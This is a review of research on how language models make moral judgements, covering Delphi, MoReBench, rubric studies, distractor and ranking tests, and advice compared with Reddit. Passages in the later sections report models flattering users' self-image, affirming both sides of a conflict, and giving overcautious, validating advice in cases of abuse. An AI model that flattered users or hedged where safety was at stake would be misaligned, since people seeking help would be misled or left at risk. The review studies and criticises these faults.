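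The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many separate judgements people made. Workers had written nearly 300,000 rules of thumb for Social Chemistry, such as "It is kind to protect the feelings of others". The developers' software turned these into many more entries by adding context, rephrasing statements as questions and introducing small punctuation and grammar errors. It also reversed some rules, so that Delphi would learn to disagree with statements such as "It is rude to protect the feelings of others".

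Jiang and colleagues started with Unicorn, a model that other researchers had made by further training T5, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, on questions that need common sense. They chose it because moral judgement often depends on facts about the world. Telling a child to touch an electric socket with a coin is wrong, for instance, because it could kill the child. They trained Unicorn on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. Given a situation, the finished system produced a label (good, bad or discretionary) and a short phrase such as "It's rude".

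### What Delphi got right

The developers asked crowdworkers to mark Delphi's answers to 1,000 examples that were not in its training data. Three people marked each answer, the majority decided, and Delphi scored 92.8%. Judging whether an answer is plausible is a more lenient test than comparing it with an independent verdict, but automatic comparison with the stored verdicts gave a similar score, 93.2%.

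With only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, Delphi already reached 86.9%. That is too few examples to cover the range of situations in the test, so Delphi must have learned most of what it needed before training on the Norm Bank. Some of that may have come from the common-sense questions rather than ordinary text.

The unseen examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so a better test is whether Delphi could judge new combinations of acts. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It labelled throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meatball rude. The developers wrote 259 such situations by adding details to simple acts, and Delphi's accuracy on them was 16.1 percentage points higher than GPT-3's. Whenever an added detail made people's judgement more or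 less favourable, Delphi's judgement changed in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also changed by the same amount.

The bear examples show more than a reaction to single words. "Save" and "please" are both pleasant words, so a program that only added up the pleasantness of each phrase would have struggled to treat them so differently.

### Errors after the public release

The team put a demonstration of Delphi online in October 2021, and it had received over four million queries by the time of the revised preprint. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) report in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that people began posting its mistakes on social media almost immediately. The developers changed the website to make clear that Delphi was only a research demonstration, and updated the software to stop racist and sexist verdicts. An early version responded to "Aborting a baby" with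 "It's murder", and a later version with "It's acceptable".

Delphi sometimes failed when a query combined a terrible act with a good purpose. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "performing genocide if it creates jobs", an unusual query of the kind on which Delphi made mistakes that people rarely make. Letting a good purpose excuse a bad act produced the right answer about the bear but the wrong one here. Few people had ever needed to write down that jobs do not justify genocide, and such cases were scarce in the Norm Bank.

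To measure prejudice, Delphi's developers combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 descriptions of people, producing sentences such as "Poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong response to 1.3% of them. The rate was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, mainly poor and homeless people, and nearly zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the sentences said that people *should have* the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because Delphi treated some of the original sentences as descriptions of the world, in which poor people often cannot exercise their rights.

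The developers then took about 78,000 of the public's queries, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. Adding these corrections to the training data cut the error rates to 0.7% and 0.1%. The corrections did not address Delphi's uneven accuracy about other cultures. Delphi labelled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

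The developers' claims became more modest over time. In the original preprint, as Talat and colleagues quote it, they described Delphi as "the first unified model of descriptive ethics" and credited it with strong moral reasoning. In the 2025 journal version, they describe a system that predicts the judgements of American participants, and acknowledge that most of these were educated and white. It also adds comparisons with newer models and introduces a version of Delphi that uses explicit moral rules. The main accuracy figure, 92.8%, is the same in the revised preprint and the journal version.

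### Which judgements count as moral

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object that many of Delphi's verdicts are not about morality. Delphi responded "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is dangerous but not unethical. It responded "You shouldn't" to drinking coffee when pregnant, which is a question of health, and gave the same answer for drinking coffee when Mormon, which is a question of religion. The word "should" is also ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" may be about what someone wants, what would serve their goals or what the rules require.

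In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues reply that they deliberately included a wide range of social norms because moral psychologists have recently argued that there is no coherent line between morality and convention. This is a fair defence of including table manners, but not of including allergies.

Fraser and colleagues tested whether Delphi distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention, using 16 stories about behaviour that is odd but harmless, such as a man putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. In earlier research, people had rated such behaviour 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi judged 11 of the 16 to be wrong and none to be discretionary, so it failed to make a distinction that people made, whatever the theoretical status of that distinction. This may be partly because its training labels put "rude" and "gross" in the same negative class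 as "wrong".

### What a short description leaves out

Delphi judged actions from written descriptions alone, and Talat and colleagues point out that such descriptions can be ambiguous. In one of Delphi's own examples, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has. Talat and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people made different choices in moral dilemmas when they acted them out in virtual reality than when they read them. If people's judgements depend on what they can see and feel, a dataset of written snippets will misrepresent some of those judgements.

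The best reply comes from Delphi's results on added details, which show that written context helps. Its developers found that Delphi was more accurate when trained on a mixture of simple and detailed examples than on simple examples alone (89.7% against 87.1%), even though the mixture was only a seventh the size of the simple set.

Someone has to decide which details to include in a description. Whoever types "killing a bear to save a child" has already noticed the child and seen why the child matters, while a person in the woods has to do this without help. Kilov and colleagues make the same criticism of moral tests in general. No accuracy score on ready-made descriptions can show whether a system could pick out the relevant details itself.

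The choice of situations matters too. Three of the five datasets drew largely or entirely on the Reddit forum that Lourie and colleagues used for Scruples. People post there about quarrels and doubtful cases, so conduct that nobody disputes is underreported. Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone could describe a representative sample of moral situations.

### Whose morality Delphi learned

Fraser and colleagues wanted to know which moral theory best fitted Delphi's answers, so they adapted questionnaires that psychologists use on people. They reworded many of the items several times because Delphi's answers varied with the phrasing.

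Delphi's answers gave more weight to personal rights and freedoms than to religion or community. Of five moral concerns that psychologists often measure, they gave the most weight to care and fairness and the least to loyalty. They supported every statement that everyone's welfare matters equally, a central idea of utilitarianism, but contradicted every statement that it can be right to harm someone for the greater good, which utilitarians also accept. Earlier studies had found similar priorities among young, liberal and highly educated Americans, and the workers who labelled the data appeared to be mostly young and educated.

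Delphi's answers did not always fit this outlook. It judged it acceptable to pull a switch to divert a runaway streetcar from five people to one, but not to push a large man off a bridge to stop the streetcar. Fraser and colleagues count the first answer as an exception, since it accepts harm to one person for the sake of others. Most people give the same pair of answers, as Hauser and colleagues found with the Denise and Frank scenarios. Delphi's answers fit ordinary opinion better than they fit any one theory, as one would expect from its training.

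Other inconsistencies are harder to excuse. Delphi disagreed that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to tradition, but also disagreed that such an action may be wrong. In five stories about disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating their dead dog, it judged the acts wrong. Fraser and colleagues had predicted that it would accept them, because people who put personal freedom first tend to do so.

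Averages cause a further problem when people disagree. In a 2021 survey, 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal in all or most. A system that must give one verdict will contradict one of these groups. Talat and colleagues object that people cannot argue with it as they could with a person. The Scruples paper proposed predicting how opinion would split instead. Fraser and colleagues reply that knowing 70% of people approve of an act does not settle whether a machine should do it.

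### The appeal to Rawls

Jiang and colleagues defend their approach to building Delphi by citing the American philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed that philosophers could discover the principles behind people's moral judgements by collecting them on many cases and looking for patterns. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a way to do this on a scale that was impossible in 1951. By 1971 Rawls had concluded that ethics must "work from both ends", so that people revise their principles to fit their judgements but also give up judgements, however popular, that conflict with principles of justice.

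The comparison is only partly convincing. Rawls wanted the considered judgements of competent people, who knew the facts and had no personal stake in the case, while Delphi learned from quick verdicts by paid workers. Delphi also gives only verdicts, not the principles Rawls was looking for. Fraser and colleagues came closer to that part of his procedure when they searched Delphi's answers for a pattern.

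Rawls's later view answers the complaint about averages, provided someone supplies the principles. For the journal version, the developers built a hybrid system that combined Delphi with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". The system collects Delphi's verdicts on a whole situation and on its parts, adds verdicts from the rules, and finds the contradictions. It then keeps the largest consistent set, giving more weight to Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation, and takes a majority vote. Its final verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was negative.

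The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi alone on a set of difficult queries from the public, but 2 points less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank examples. Users can also see and change the rule or verdict that produced a result, which partly meets the objection that nobody can argue with Delphi. The developers say they chose Gert's rules to show that the method works and do not endorse them over others. Anyone who used the system in earnest would have to defend their choice of rules.

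Talat and colleagues would prefer not to build such systems. They compare AI to a car, which is safer with seat belts even though a seat belt has no understanding of ethics. Jiang and colleagues reply that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as which job applicants to reject, and that regulation and human supervision cannot keep up. They agree that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

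### What later models changed

Delphi's developers concluded that general-purpose models lack moral sense and need a "moral textbook" like the Norm Bank, but their own comparisons support a different conclusion.

| Model | Preparation for the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | Up to 30 worked examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | None | 79.5% |
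| Delphi | Training on the Norm Bank | 92.8% |

Thirty examples closed more than two-thirds of the gap between GPT-3 and Delphi. They could show GPT-3 what sort of answer the test required, but they could not have taught it what people think about bears, libraries and funerals. GPT-3 must already have had most of the moral information, and the original GPT-3 had only been through pretraining. This is the best evidence from these experiments that a model can learn a good deal of everyday morality by predicting text. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are harder to interpret because both models had also been through post-training. Both are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models need.

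Several of Delphi's failures came from the form of its answers, which were limited to a label and a short phrase. It could not explain that an allergy is a medical matter, ask what else was at stake, or report that Americans disagree about abortion, all of which current chatbots can do.

Other failures have persisted. Delphi's verdicts changed with the wording of a question, as did those of the leading models that Libert and colleagues tested in 2026. Delphi also missed many local norms, as did the models in Eriksson and colleagues' study. Fluent explanations can make both problems harder to notice, because a user who asks once sees one well-argued answer, not the different one that another wording would have produced.

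## How well current models judge moral cases

Delphi answered with a label and a short phrase, so its developers could ask people whether they agreed. A current chatbot answers a moral question with several paragraphs, and two good answers may reach opposite conclusions. Researchers have to decide what a good answer contains before they can grade one.

### Grading answers against philosophers' lists

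*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. In 59% of them a person needs advice, and in the rest an AI system has to decide what to do itself. Each dilemma has a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, worked on the rubrics. One expert wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma and another revised them, for a total of 23,018.

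In one dilemma, a team is close to a Himalayan summit where it could collect data that might help patients who are short of oxygen. The weather is about to turn, so this is the only chance of the season. Alex, the most reliable climber, has become slightly confused, which may be the start of altitude sickness. The team's physiologist wants to carry on and offers to keep watch. An answer gains 3 points for considering that the strongest climber's symptoms could mean danger for the others, and 2 for mentioning that the team may lose its grant. Negative criteria describe mistakes, such as leaving Alex behind with the physiologist, and an answer gains those points by avoiding them. The score is

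100 × (weight of the criteria satisfied) ÷ (weight of all the criteria)

The weights in this rubric add up to 51 if minus signs are ignored, and 6 of those points are for avoiding mistakes, so a blank page would score about 12%. A guide who wrote only "Turn back now, because a confused climber can die up here" would lose most of the points, though this may be the best advice. The scoring favours thorough answers, but thoroughness is only part of good judgement.

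Another language model labels whether an answer meets each criterion. In a check of 7,176 labels, its labels matched an expert's at least as well as a second expert's did. The final answers of 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 63.4 and 77.6, averaging 72.3. The models satisfied 85% of criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 65% of those about how the considerations fit together and which matter more.

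It is hard to say whether 72 is a good score, because longer answers tend to score higher. The two lowest-scoring models, both versions of Claude, wrote about 2,100 to 2,300 characters per answer, while all the others wrote more than 4,000. Across the 14 models, average length and score correlate at about 0.75, mostly because of those two.

A competent person would not score 100 either. Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write good essays of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, and these averaged 0.53 and 0.55 in two groups. The paper's formula gives scores from −1 to 1, on which those averages would equal about 77 out of 100. But its text describes a scale from 0 to 100, so they might instead mean 53 and 55. On either reading, the experts' essays missed a good part of what other philosophers had put in the rubrics.

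The two groups argued for opposite conclusions but scored about the same, so the rubrics do not seem to favour one verdict. According to *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's commentary on the paper, the rubrics separate bad reasoning from good but do not reliably separate medium quality from high.

Another 150 dilemmas required the models to reason within a named moral theory. They averaged 77 for Kant's ethics and 76 for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 69 for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. Chiu and colleagues suggest that academics may have written more about the first two theories, or that training on human preferences may favour them. The first explanation would fit the pattern that models perform best on the topics people write about most, but testing it would require counting the relevant texts.

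### When models write the lists

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark compares two tasks. A philosopher writing a rubric tries to list everything relevant, while a model answering a question chooses what to mention. They therefore had models write rubrics from the philosophers' instructions and checked how much of each human rubric appeared in the model's version. The table shows the results for 100 dilemmas, with each criterion weighted by importance.

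| Model | Human points found in the model's own rubric | Score of the model's ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The results for Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini suggest that leading models know most of the considerations that philosophers list but leave some out when they answer a question. The results for the four small models make that conclusion less certain. Llama 3.2 3B, with only 3 billion weights, came within 8 points of the best model, and Mistral 7B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. In ordinary answers, by contrast, the best and worst of these models were 18 points apart.

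Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge and that organising it into an answer is harder. But the measure may also be too easy. For each human criterion, a judging model checked whether any item in the other list made the same point. A model could write a broad item such as "Considers the effects on everyone involved" without understanding anything about mountains, and that item could still count as a match for the lost grant, the damaged reputations, the burden on the other climbers and the patients who might have benefited.

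Long lists also have more chances to match. GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and Claude Opus 4.6 about 28, compared with 23 for the philosophers. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also averaged 23 and still captured 83.6% of the human points. But the lists might match because they cover broad considerations that apply to many dilemmas. A simple control would compare each human rubric with the model's list for a different dilemma, or with the same all-purpose list each time. If an all-purpose list captured 75% of the human points, then 81.2% would show very little insight into the case. Zhu and Lazar report no such control, so their figures cannot separate moral insight from a good stock of generic considerations.

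The models' rubrics also included many points that the philosophers' did not. In comparisons with 11 models on 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the human side, 5,748 points appeared only in the model's rubric and 2,542 only in the human one. Some of the additions are perceptive. In one case, a music journalist must decide whether to celebrate a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4's rubric included the point that the journalist's lifelong love of the band might bias the decision. The philosophers had noted that the other band members might be blameless, and that someone else might write the piece if this journalist refused.

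However, about 45% of the models' additions concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting concrete steps. These would suit almost any dilemma, and Zhu and Lazar accept that advice about how to reason may not count as a moral consideration. On consequences, harms and benefits, the models made 878 additions and the philosophers 917.

Finally, they argue that humans wrote many of the criteria badly. The instructions were to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but under one rubric an answer had to say that refusing medication would leave a therapist unsure how to proceed. GPT-5.4 judged 44% of the 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas too narrow and reworded them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

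The complaint about the therapist criterion is fair, so part of the original shortfall came from the wording. But easier criteria will raise anyone's score. After the rewording, Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. A test on which those two models score almost the same is of little use for measuring moral judgement. Narrow criteria, despite their faults, can also give credit for noticing what is special about a case, which Aristotle thought was the hard part of practical wisdom.

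Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a problem with both versions of the test. A model can gain points for mentioning considerations it didn't use, and it can lose points if it leaves out something it did consider. For example, the guide who says "Turn back now" may have considered the grant and quickly dismissed it.

### Noticing what matters when the case is noisy

Real moral problems arrive mixed up with a great deal that does not matter. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested whether models still notice the same moral features when someone adds irrelevant material. Lazar was also a co-author of this study. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write short cases covering harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, set among friends, at work, in public institutions and among outsiders, and kept 1,000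 of them. They then added one of three kinds of noise:

- a short happy, sad or neutral story placed before the case
- irrelevant details within the case
- an unrelated chat from earlier in the conversation

Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise. The researchers turned the listed features into embeddings, matched each feature with the closest one in the other list and averaged the similarities. The models' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86.

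This study measured the similarity between lists for two unrelated cases, which is the kind of control that the rubric comparison needed. The average was 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, so much of any score comes from the general way models write about morals. The noisy lists scored well above that level. A much weaker model, with half a billion weights, fell to about the level of unrelated cases under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect failure.

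The method cannot establish that the features were the right ones. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gave the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable. The noise also changed how many features most models listed. The researchers think the models divided the same content differently, but they cannot rule out that some real considerations were added or dropped.

The emotional stories came from a less reassuring experiment, reported in Shaw and colleagues (2026), *Are language models sensitive to morally irrelevant distractors?* Zhu and Lazar report that irrelevant emotional material could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. A sad story about a stranger's dog should not affect a model's judgement of whether someone may read a flatmate's letters, but it seems that such stories can.

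The two findings are compatible because Kilov and colleagues compared lists of considerations, while Shaw and colleagues looked at judgements. A model could list the same considerations in both versions of a case but weigh them differently. It would then have fairly stable knowledge of what matters but apply it inconsistently. That is a serious weakness in an adviser, just as it would be poor judgement for a person to name every reason for and against reading the letters and then decide according to mood.

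*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports another weakness. People tend to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, as they did in Cushman and colleagues' experiment. The models had this bias more strongly than people did, and usually preferred doing nothing. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model might say no both to "Should I report my colleague?" and to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?"

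### Testing whether models rank moral wrongs

Someone who thinks that betrayal is worse than theft, and that theft is worse than rudeness, should also think that betrayal is worse than rudeness. Choices that fit together in this way are transitive. If the person instead judges rudeness worse than betrayal, no ranking of the three can explain their choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) used transitivity as a minimal test. A model that weighs one kind of wrong against another should at least make choices that some ranking could explain, even if nobody agrees with that ranking.

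The researchers gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each described act violated one of seven principles, including those against physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness and disloyalty. The six sets of descriptions ranged from more to less severe, and every pair was presented in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each answer instead of asking repeatedly, then tested three accounts of how a ranking might underlie the choices.

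| Account | Sets of choices that fit |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least nine-tenths of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The first result is far better than chance. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if a coin flip decided each pair, the choices would fit a single ranking only about once in 400 attempts. GPT-5.2 did best, with choices that fit the first account in 10 of its 12 sets and the much stricter second account in 6.

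The order of the options is a greater problem. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation, but when the options were reversed it ranked physical harm second from last, and nearly the whole ranking was reversed. A tendency to favour whichever option comes first could have this effect. It could also produce a consistent ranking if the principles always appeared in the same sequence, so some of the 36 successes may reflect the order of the options more than moral judgement.

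Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's choices over severity and order, which hid all this. Four of the five models then produced a consistent ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, as most people had in an earlier study. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Many studies that report agreement between models and people rely on similar averages. These can show that a model has learned the general trend of human opinion, but not that it will apply that opinion in a given case.

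The models had to answer at once, whereas current chatbots often write out their reasoning first, which sometimes leads them to different conclusions. The experiment is therefore good evidence of models' immediate reactions but weaker evidence of the advice a chatbot would give after reasoning. People's moral choices also vary with the order of the options.

### Knowing when a rule does not apply

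Exceptions test tacit knowledge more directly, because few people who can state the rule against jumping a queue could list the cases in which jumping it is fine. In *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Jin, Levine and colleagues collected cases in which breaking such a rule might be acceptable and compared models' verdicts with people's. They got better predictions of people's verdicts by asking a model a series of questions, such as what the rule is for and who would be better or worse off if someone broke it. The questions contained no verdicts, so the model must already have had some of the knowledge it needed but failed to use it without help.

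That result is dated, since it came from models several generations older than today's. But it is consistent with the later finding that models mention more considerations when asked to list them than when asked for an answer. It also suggests that knowing a rule's purpose can partly replace a list of exceptions. Someone who understands that queues exist to share out waiting fairly can work out that asking the cashier for a spoon does no harm.

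A recent test concerns a less obvious exception. When somebody breaks a norm, others may disapprove without it being just anyone's place to say so. *Beyond Right and Wrong* found that models predict more punishment than people do. Its researchers asked 871 people how family and close friends, acquaintances and strangers would react to 450 breaches of everyday norms. People chose "do nothing" 22% of the time for those closest to the offender, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. They chose direct confrontation 35% of the time for those closest to the offender and 8% for strangers.

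Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, overestimated how often observers would gossip or confront someone verbally, and their predictions got worse as the observer became more distant. The leading models did predict inaction more often when the observer was a stranger, so they had learned part of the pattern. When asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

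Reporting bias could explain these errors, since a witness who doesn't intervene has little to write about. The errors are the clearest sign in these studies that models may lack some knowledge, but the researchers did not measure how often the models' training texts describe restraint.

### Advice from models and from Reddit

Online forums provide a different comparison, because their members advise real people and vote on the best advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compares the highest-voted substantial reply to each of 11,565 posts on a Reddit relationship forum with advice from four models. In one post, a man who had saved for eight years while living with his parents resented having to pay for most of a house. The top reply called him selfish and told him to break up with his girlfriend because she deserved better. A model thanked him for sharing his feelings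 and suggested that he reflect on his priorities.

The models often used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as frequently as people did, so they seem to have recognised many of the same problems. But in the human replies, language giving permission to act was about five times as common as language that only validated feelings, while in the models' replies validation was about four times as common as permission.

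van Nuenen looked separately at 153 posts on which the forum largely agreed, meaning that at least 70% of the substantial replies used language about leaving. Most involved abuse, discovered infidelity or threats to safety. Here the models recommended leaving about half as often as people did. If they held back only because a case was unclear, the gap should have been smallest for these posts, but it was larger than average.

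Some of this increase comes from how van Nuenen selected the posts, since choosing those in which many people said "leave" necessarily raises the human figure. The result still shows that the models' advice did not keep pace with the forum's as its members became more certain. The study also counted words from prepared lists, which can miss the meaning of a sentence. However, two people who read 50 pairs of replies almost always agreed about which reply was more certain or more in favour of leaving.

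Van Nuenen points out that the forum is not a standard of good advice. Votes reward bluntness, and readers hear only one side. Telling someone to leave also assumes that they have money and somewhere to go. It is still worrying that a model's caution changed so little between unhappy and violent relationships, because caution that may be wise in the first case may be dangerous in the second.

Other studies suggest that models' answers are too favourable to the person asking. According to van Nuenen's summary, the ELEPHANT benchmark (2025) found that models tend to protect users' self-image and to affirm both sides of a moral conflict, so two flatmates who each asked about the same quarrel might both come away feeling justified. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) found that different models often gave conflicting judgements on everyday dilemmas. Training on similar texts evidently does not give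 models the same moral outlook, so differences in how developers select data and train their models must matter too.

### Missing knowledge or post-training

Models can recognise when a partner's behaviour is gaslighting, which they could not do without the relevant knowledge. Their reluctance to say "leave" therefore looks more like a habit in how they answer, and post-training is an obvious possible source. Human raters may prefer warm, balanced replies, and companies have good reason to avoid being blamed for a divorce. Van Nuenen calls safety training one plausible cause, along with the general design of assistants and the averaging of many kinds of advice in the training data.

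The study could not separate these causes. Van Nuenen gave the models each post without instructing them to answer as forum members, in order to see their default behaviour. A useful follow-up would give the same model the same post twice, asking once for advice and once for a prediction of the most popular reply. If the model predicted "leave him" but advised a calm conversation, that would show it had learned the forum's norm and that its advice differed for some other reason. The four models were also cheap, such as GPT-4.1-nano and Ministral 8B, and larger models may behave differently.

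Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without post-training, and concluded that post-training was the likely source of the biases they found, a preference for inaction and for answering "no". This suggests that post-training can make a chatbot's moral advice worse than what it learned from text would allow. Critics who test only finished chatbots may therefore blame the text for faults that developers added later.

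Post-training is a less convincing explanation when a model fails at prediction. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, the models had to predict what observers would do, and training them to be cautious or flattering would not obviously make them expect more confrontation than people do. The same applies to Eriksson and colleagues' study, in which models had to estimate the ratings of people in other societies. Post-training might still distort such predictions, for example by teaching a model to treat every wrong as something to address. Testing the same models before and after post-training would show how much of the error was there from the start.

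## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its judgement

Suppose a chatbot advises someone to tell a friend the truth about a dull wedding speech, and gives as its reason that the friend's job may depend on it. That is a good reason, but it may not be why the chatbot gave the advice. If the chatbot would have recommended honesty even if the job were not at stake, the job did not produce the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the answer.

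Critics who say that models cannot explain their judgements may mean that the models give no reasons, give bad ones, or give reasons that played no part in the judgement. Unlike Delphi, current chatbots give plenty of reasons, many of them good, so the main doubt is whether those reasons affect their judgements.

### Comparing models' reasons with people's

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that people and models choose for the same verdicts. The study used 500 short items from the ETHICS dataset, 100 from each of its five parts. Seven models and three people from a pool of five judged each item. The leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items, about as often as the people agreed with each other.

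When the judges thought an everyday act was wrong, they also ticked the principles it violated. The list had ten, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. The researchers measured how far two judges' ticks matched by Jaccard overlap, which is

number of principles both judges ticked ÷ number of principles at least one of them ticked

Suppose a man reads his flatmate's letters after promising not to. One judge ticks promise-keeping and respect, and another ticks respect and harm. They share one of the three principles ticked between them, so their overlap is 0.33. If the second judge had ticked only respect, the overlap would be 0.5. Two people can therefore have a low overlap even when they condemn the same act partly for the same reason.

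| What the judges chose | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles that an everyday act violated | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles at stake in an excuse for not doing a duty | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| How the excuse related to the duty | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why someone did or did not deserve something | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The last two rows show the share of identical answers, because judges could pick only one option.

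On everyday acts, the reasons chosen by a person and a model overlapped by 0.35, and those chosen by two people overlapped by 0.42. The difference is small, and Machidon and colleagues give no margin of error for it. It comes from at most 100 items and five annotators with similar Central European backgrounds, so one annotator who habitually ticked extra boxes could have changed it. The 0.35 figure also seems to include the four weaker models. The difference is therefore poor evidence that models' reasons differ from people's much more than people's reasons differ from each other's.

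The overlap of 0.69 between leading models is more striking, because someone who asks a second chatbot for its reasons will probably get much the same ones, whereas a second person is more likely to raise something new.

In the totals, people and models also differed in some consistent ways. For the items about excuses, people most often called the excuse irrelevant to the duty (38% of choices), while the leading models most often called it morally wrong (57%). In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses because the car is stolen. The people and models all rejected this excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant and all the models called it morally wrong. Both descriptions seem fair, since stealing a car is wrong and has nothing to do with the toll. In another item, someone who is supposed to walk the dog soon says they walked it yesterday. All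 three people called this irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong, which is harder to defend.

Some of the differences concern relationships. In the items about excuses, the people chose promise-keeping more often than any other principle, and the models chose it far less often. In an item about what people deserve, all three annotators thought a man who had sold a customer a nice truck could reasonably expect the customer to recommend him, but the leading models disagreed. The models may have missed an ordinary expectation of reciprocity, though three people from one region are weak evidence of what is ordinary.

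Machidon and colleagues stress that their comparison does not show what caused any of the verdicts. The human annotators may also have judged first and found a principle afterwards.

### Do models only sound wise?

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect that models have learned to talk like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They scored models' answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. People at the lowest two stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, those at the middle two to others' expectations and society's rules, and those at the highest two to rights and universal principles.

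Thirteen models answered six well-known dilemmas. In one, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Of more than 600 answers, 86% fell into the two highest stages of moral reasoning and 10% into the fourth. The researchers estimate that about 20% of people reason at the two highest stages and about half at the fourth.

These results do not establish ventriloquism. Kohlberg used the Heinz dilemma, and textbooks print it with sample answers for each stage, so a model could have learned from them what a Stage 6 answer looks like. But a model that reasoned well might give the same answer. The models also learned from people's writing, in which people tend to present their best arguments, so there is no obvious reason why they should pass through the same stages as a growing child.

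The comparison with people is weak too. Kasat and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment as a source for their human baseline, but in that experiment people chose whom a self-driving car should spare, and nobody scored their reasons by stage. Three other language models scored the models' answers. Their average scores were close (5.35 to 5.47), but no human checked the scoring. Developers train models to give answers that appeal to rights and principles, so models may also overrate such answers when they act as judges. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also accept that their interpretation may be circular because Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers reward.

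They also conclude that models gave "logically indistinguishable" answers to different dilemmas, because a measure of consistency called the intraclass correlation was above 0.90. But very different answers might both score 5, such as one about Heinz that appeals to the right to life and one about a lifeboat that appeals to a fair lottery. The calculation also compared models with each other across the dilemmas, so a high value means that models with higher scores on one dilemma tend to have higher scores on the others. It does not show that any model answers every dilemma in the same way.

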